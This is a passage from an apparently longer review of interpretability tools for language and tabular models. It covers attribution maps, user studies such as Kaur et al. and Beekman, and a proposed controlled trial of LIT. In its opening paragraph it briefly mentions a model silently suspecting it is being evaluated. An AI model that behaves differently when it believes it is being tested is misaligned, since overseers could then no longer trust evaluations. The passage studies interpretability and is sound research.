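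Karvonen and colleagues concede that predicting the effects of edits has no direct use, because anyone with access to the model could run the edits instead. They treat the test as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was being evaluated. But a clean edit can answer most of the questions that arise in LIT and Errudite. For example, a developer who wonders whether the word "not" matters can delete it and rerun the model.

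For such a developer, attribution is mainly useful for choosing which edits to try. It saves more computation when the input is longer and each run takes more computation. Testing a 20-word review by deleting each word in turn takes only 20 runs of a classifier, so attribution saves little. Doing the same for a 1,000-word prompt, with 30 responses per deletion, takes 30,000 responses, whereas testing only the ten highest-scoring words takes 300.

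Those savings depend on how near the top the true cause ranks, which mean rank measures. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments, the gradient norm ranked the planted tokens in the first one or two places on average. When the gradient's components were averaged instead, the tokens' average rank was between 43 and 74, which is worse than guessing.

Guessing may rival these tools at finding causes. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. Still, a language model that reads the prompt may often suggest good edits without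 an attribution map.

Attribution is probably more useful when nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to ask about. An odd-looking cluster of maps revealed the "redirect talk:" comments, and finding them by reading would have meant going through thousands of comments. For single prompts, CHIVE could be used to test directly whether attribution helps. One investigator would get the gradient scores and another only the conversation, each would be allowed five edits, and the test would count how often each finds an edit that changes the behaviour by 50 points.

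## What practitioners do with these tools

CHIVE uses language models as investigators. People who use the same kinds of tool can also misread a display, trust it too much or stop using it. Studies of users are hard to compare because they measure four outcomes: whether people like a tool, whether they form hypotheses with it, whether those hypotheses are true, and whether the model improves as a result. A tool can do well on the first two and still leave users with false beliefs about their model.

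### Data scientists who misread the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 practitioners at a large technology company analyse a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used the SHAP package to explain a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so its plots show exactly how it works. Everyone got a tutorial and a notebook with the tool already set up.

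The researchers had built six common problems into the task. To imitate badly handled missing values, for example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. They asked a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of suspicion in the answer.

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems, and the easiest two hardly depended on the plots. Ten people doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified examples were too few to plan improvements from. The other four problems were in the data itself, and participants made 11 of a possible 44 discoveries there. Four people noticed the odd ages, three noticed two columns with the same information, three questioned the arbitrary bands for working hours, and one spotted a type of employer listed under three names.

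They were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A third admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but was reassured by the package's popularity. Popularity made some users less careful here, although download and star counts indicate attention rather than usefulness.

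All 11 participants had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems without one. In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it about as ready for deployment. Only 5.6% of survey participants could accurately explain the scores on a plot of a single prediction, and 55% did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

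These were tables of data, and a salience map over text has no axis to misread, but users still have to interpret the number that its shading represents. They can easily forget that some maps, such as AllenNLP Interpret's, don't show the direction of a word's effect.

### A controlled experiment with the What-If Tool

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad* by randomly assigning 119 practitioners to one of five set-ups. They asked them five multiple-choice questions about the same census data and a model trained on it. One set-up was Google's What-If Tool, whose interactive approach LIT inherited.

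| Set-up | People | Time on questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 min | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Additive model's plots | 24 | 3.9 min | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 min | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 min | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 min | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

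People with any of the four tools answered faster and less accurately than people without one, although the researchers had expected the interactive tools to encourage more careful thought. Accuracy was 17 percentage points lower (the paper says 17%), a drop of more than a quarter from the control group's score. The paper attributes this to bounded rationality, meaning that people have limited time and attention, so they stop when an answer seems good enough. It says people could get such an answer quickly from ready-made plots, while the interactive tools were so tiring that people gave up exploring. One participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles".

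The control group also had some explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features, and its hints led to further output, but participants had to do more of the work themselves, reading more documentation and writing more code than the other groups. The hints alone can't explain their better score, because the What-If Tool's users used more hints and scored only 42%.

All four tool groups scored close to 40%, the score expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The What-If Tool's users chose 21 accurate answers, 75 plausible ones and 19 plainly wrong ones, while guessing would produce about 23, 69 and 23. The tools may have misled people who were trying, or some participants may have clicked through the questions without using the tools much.

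Random assignment should spread careless participants evenly across the groups, but they may have been more likely to abandon the control task. That task was meant to be the hardest, and the researchers had added hints to it to limit drop-out. Drop-out figures for each group would help settle this. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the tools did not help than that they did harm.

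The evidence also comes from first-time use, with fixed questions and tabular data. Even so, one question asked which change to a person's details would reverse the prediction, and the What-If Tool is designed to answer that by letting users edit a row. People evidently did not use this feature well enough to raise their overall score.

Participants who answered more accurately tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25). High confidence after using a tool is therefore poor evidence that the user has understood the model.

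### What stops people who work with text

In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied practitioners' difficulties outside a test setting. They looked at how 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company discovered and adopted new interpretability methods. The team included Tenney, Wexler and Pushkarna, who had all worked on the original LIT paper.

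The practitioners worked on different tasks but had nearly the same problems. *From Discovery to Adoption* traces these problems to how people formulate a problem, the social nature of an investigation, and the lack of standard practices for work that involves several parts of an organisation. A better attribution method would solve none of these problems. A salience map might show that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting", but a developer still has to decide whether that matters and persuade whoever maintains the data to change it.

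One practitioner in *Interpreting Interpretability* found it hard to evaluate what the tool showed when starting "without a hypothesis". The advice to notice something, form a hypothesis and then edit the input assumes that the user can already form a hypothesis.

Ashtari and colleagues then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. They concluded that people who call themselves experts are "perpetual intermediates", who benefit from regular help with the methods while they work, whatever their previous experience. This is probably because many people need a particular method only occasionally and half forget it between uses. If so, a tutorial on the first day won't be enough, and a note beside the salience map explaining what its scores mean would be more useful.

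This finding is about what has to happen before a tool can have any of the four outcomes. It comes from one company and doesn't show how much the proposed help would improve anyone's analysis.

### Eight practitioners and a diagnostic toolkit

For *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Beekman (2026) built a toolkit with 13 diagnostic methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, and 17 metrics. Eight practitioners each used it for about 30 minutes while thinking aloud. Four examined a summariser and four examined a model that simplified text, both for an imaginary academic search system. The study had no comparison group, and participants had no particular bug to find.

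The thesis has three core findings:

1. **People start with a baseline.** They ran the model with its original settings and read some outputs before trying anything more elaborate. The abstract calls this universal, but the results section counts seven of the eight.
2. **They combine several kinds of evidence.** Participants checked metrics against individual outputs, and most wanted to compare runs to see whether a change had made a difference.
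3. **Three obstacles limit how far they get.** People had trouble interpreting the methods, the toolkit lacked features to connect one step to the next, and technical limits interrupted their work.

Six participants needed outside help with unfamiliar methods or metrics, such as an explanation from a language model or a definition they looked up. Even after learning what a metric measured, they often did not know what to do about a bad score.

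Several requests were about the steps before and after an explanation. One participant wanted to change the prompt for a particularly bad output and rerun only that example. Another wanted to clean the data and run the model on the new version. Participants also wanted to label individual outputs with the problems they noticed, but the toolkit only allowed labels for whole runs. A salience map for a single prediction doesn't help with any of these tasks. LIT already lets users edit and rerun one example or save a slice, which supports the case for combining these operations with attribution, though nobody in this study used LIT.

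All eight participants described plans for several rounds of changes and comparisons, but none completed a full round. Half an hour without training may have been too short. Beekman designed the toolkit and also analysed the sessions, and he recruited participants through his supervisors' contacts.

Participants liked the toolkit anyway, rating its attractiveness at 1.83 on a scale from −3 to +3, although clarity scored only 0.97, below the questionnaire's benchmark average. One participant combined SHAP scores, test results and sample outputs, and concluded that the model "seems like quite the random guesser". This hypothesis had more support than a single attribution map could have provided, but the study did not test it.

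An earlier thesis at the same university distinguishes more clearly between whether practitioners like a tool and whether it helps them improve a model. Nelen (2024), in *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, interviewed data scientists about their needs, then built a tool with attribution, uncertainty scores and explanations of why a model preferred one output to another. In the evaluation, the tool fitted their workflow and helped them understand the model, but the explanations did not give them what they needed to raise the model's accuracy or act on an error analysis.

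### Which outcomes the studies measured

The table shows how rarely a study of users gets beyond opinions and hypotheses.

| Study | Users like the tool | Users form hypotheses | Hypotheses are true | Model improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur, Nori and colleagues | ratings of trust and confidence | signs of suspicion | compared with planted problems | not measured |
| Kaur, Conrad and colleagues | usability ratings | not measured | answers compared with known correct ones | not measured |
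| Beekman | ratings of experience and workload | observed | not measured | not measured |
| Nelen | satisfaction ratings | users' reports of understanding | not measured | users' judgement |
| Errudite's ten-person study | ratings | findings counted | users' own confidence | not measured |

iSEA's three interviews and the studies of CafGa and LLM Analyzer also dealt mainly with opinions and behaviour. The CheckList experiment did count bugs, but CheckList is a way of writing tests, so its success doesn't show that attribution or slicing would help.

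Improvement is the hardest outcome to credit to a tool. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives an example from image recognition, in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method in 2013 to find a classifier that set a new standard on the ImageNet benchmark. This shows that attribution can contribute to a better model, but not how often that happens or whether the same researchers would have found an equally good classifier by trying several designs and comparing their scores.

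### Why a fair comparison is hard

The people who build and debug language models are few and busy, which is one reason the studies of Errudite, iSEA and the Delft toolkit had only three to ten participants. Studies this small can detect only large effects. In the experiment with the What-If Tool, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With that much variation, a study needs about 20 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point difference, and about 90 per group for an 8-point difference.

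Learning time can bias a comparison between a new tool and a notebook either way. Participants may have used notebooks for years, so a short session favours the notebook. But if researchers give a day of training only to the group using the new tool, the training itself may help that group ask better questions.

Open-ended tasks resemble real work but are hard to score. If a participant reports that a summariser handles medical papers badly, somebody has to define "badly", collect medical papers and test the claim. Multiple-choice questions avoid this, but they supply hypotheses that practitioners would normally think of themselves. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues describe a similar conflict over equipment, because practitioners have their own set-ups but an experiment needs everyone to use the same one.

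Vague claims about the tools also make them harder to test. According to an article in ACM Queue, researchers develop interpretability methods for narrow technical objectives but claim broad and often underspecified uses for them. A trial can't test whether a tool "helps people understand a model" until someone specifies what those people should be able to do after using it.

### A feasible trial

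One manageable study would give 32 practitioners the same four versions of a film-review classifier, each with two planted faults, and switch LIT's three operations on and off. One fault might be that the model treats an actor's name as a sign of a good review, which a salience map could reveal. Another might be poor accuracy on very long reviews, which is easier to see in a slice. Before the trial, the organisers would test whether each model had learned its faults.

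Each participant would get an hour of training on LIT, then spend 30 minutes on each of the four models:

- **Half the participants** would work once with none of the operations and once with each pair: attribution and slicing, attribution and editing, and slicing and editing.
- **The other half** would work once with each operation alone and once with all three.

Each participant would have each operation in two of their four sessions, so their results with and without it could be compared. Each of the eight combinations would occur in 16 sessions. The organisers would rotate the models so that no combination always came with the easiest faults, and vary the order to spread out the effects of practice and fatigue.

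In every session, participants would also have the dataset, the predictions and a notebook that could run the model. "Without editing" would mean without LIT's editing panel, so participants could still write code to change a review. This would test what the tool adds to normal practice, whereas banning participants from rerunning the model would make LIT look better than it is. The rule on language-model assistants would have to be the same in every session, since some of Beekman's participants used one.

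The trial could then measure all four outcomes separately:

1. **Liking:** participants rate the set-up after each session.
2. **Hypotheses:** they write down each suspected fault in a form specific enough to test, such as "adding this actor's name makes a negative review more likely to count as positive".
3. **Truth:** people who don't know which operations were available test every claim on new reviews. They count planted faults, real but unplanted faults and false claims separately.
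4. **Improvement:** each participant chooses up to 500 training reviews to remove or relabel. The organisers retrain the model and measure its accuracy on the faulty cases and on ordinary reviews. Retraining without 500 random reviews provides a baseline.

Two faults per session would give 128 opportunities to find a fault with each operation and 128 without it. If the results were independent, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of faults found from 40% to 57%. Results from the same person are not fully independent, so the analysis would have to allow for that. Detecting an increase half as large would take about four times as many people. The trial could estimate the average effect of each operation fairly well, but it would be too small to show reliably whether the three work better together than their separate effects suggest.

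Participants would need about three hours each, or 96 hours in total. They would know that each model was faulty, which developers at work often don't know. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so one of the four models should have faults that arose in ordinary training and that earlier edits had confirmed.
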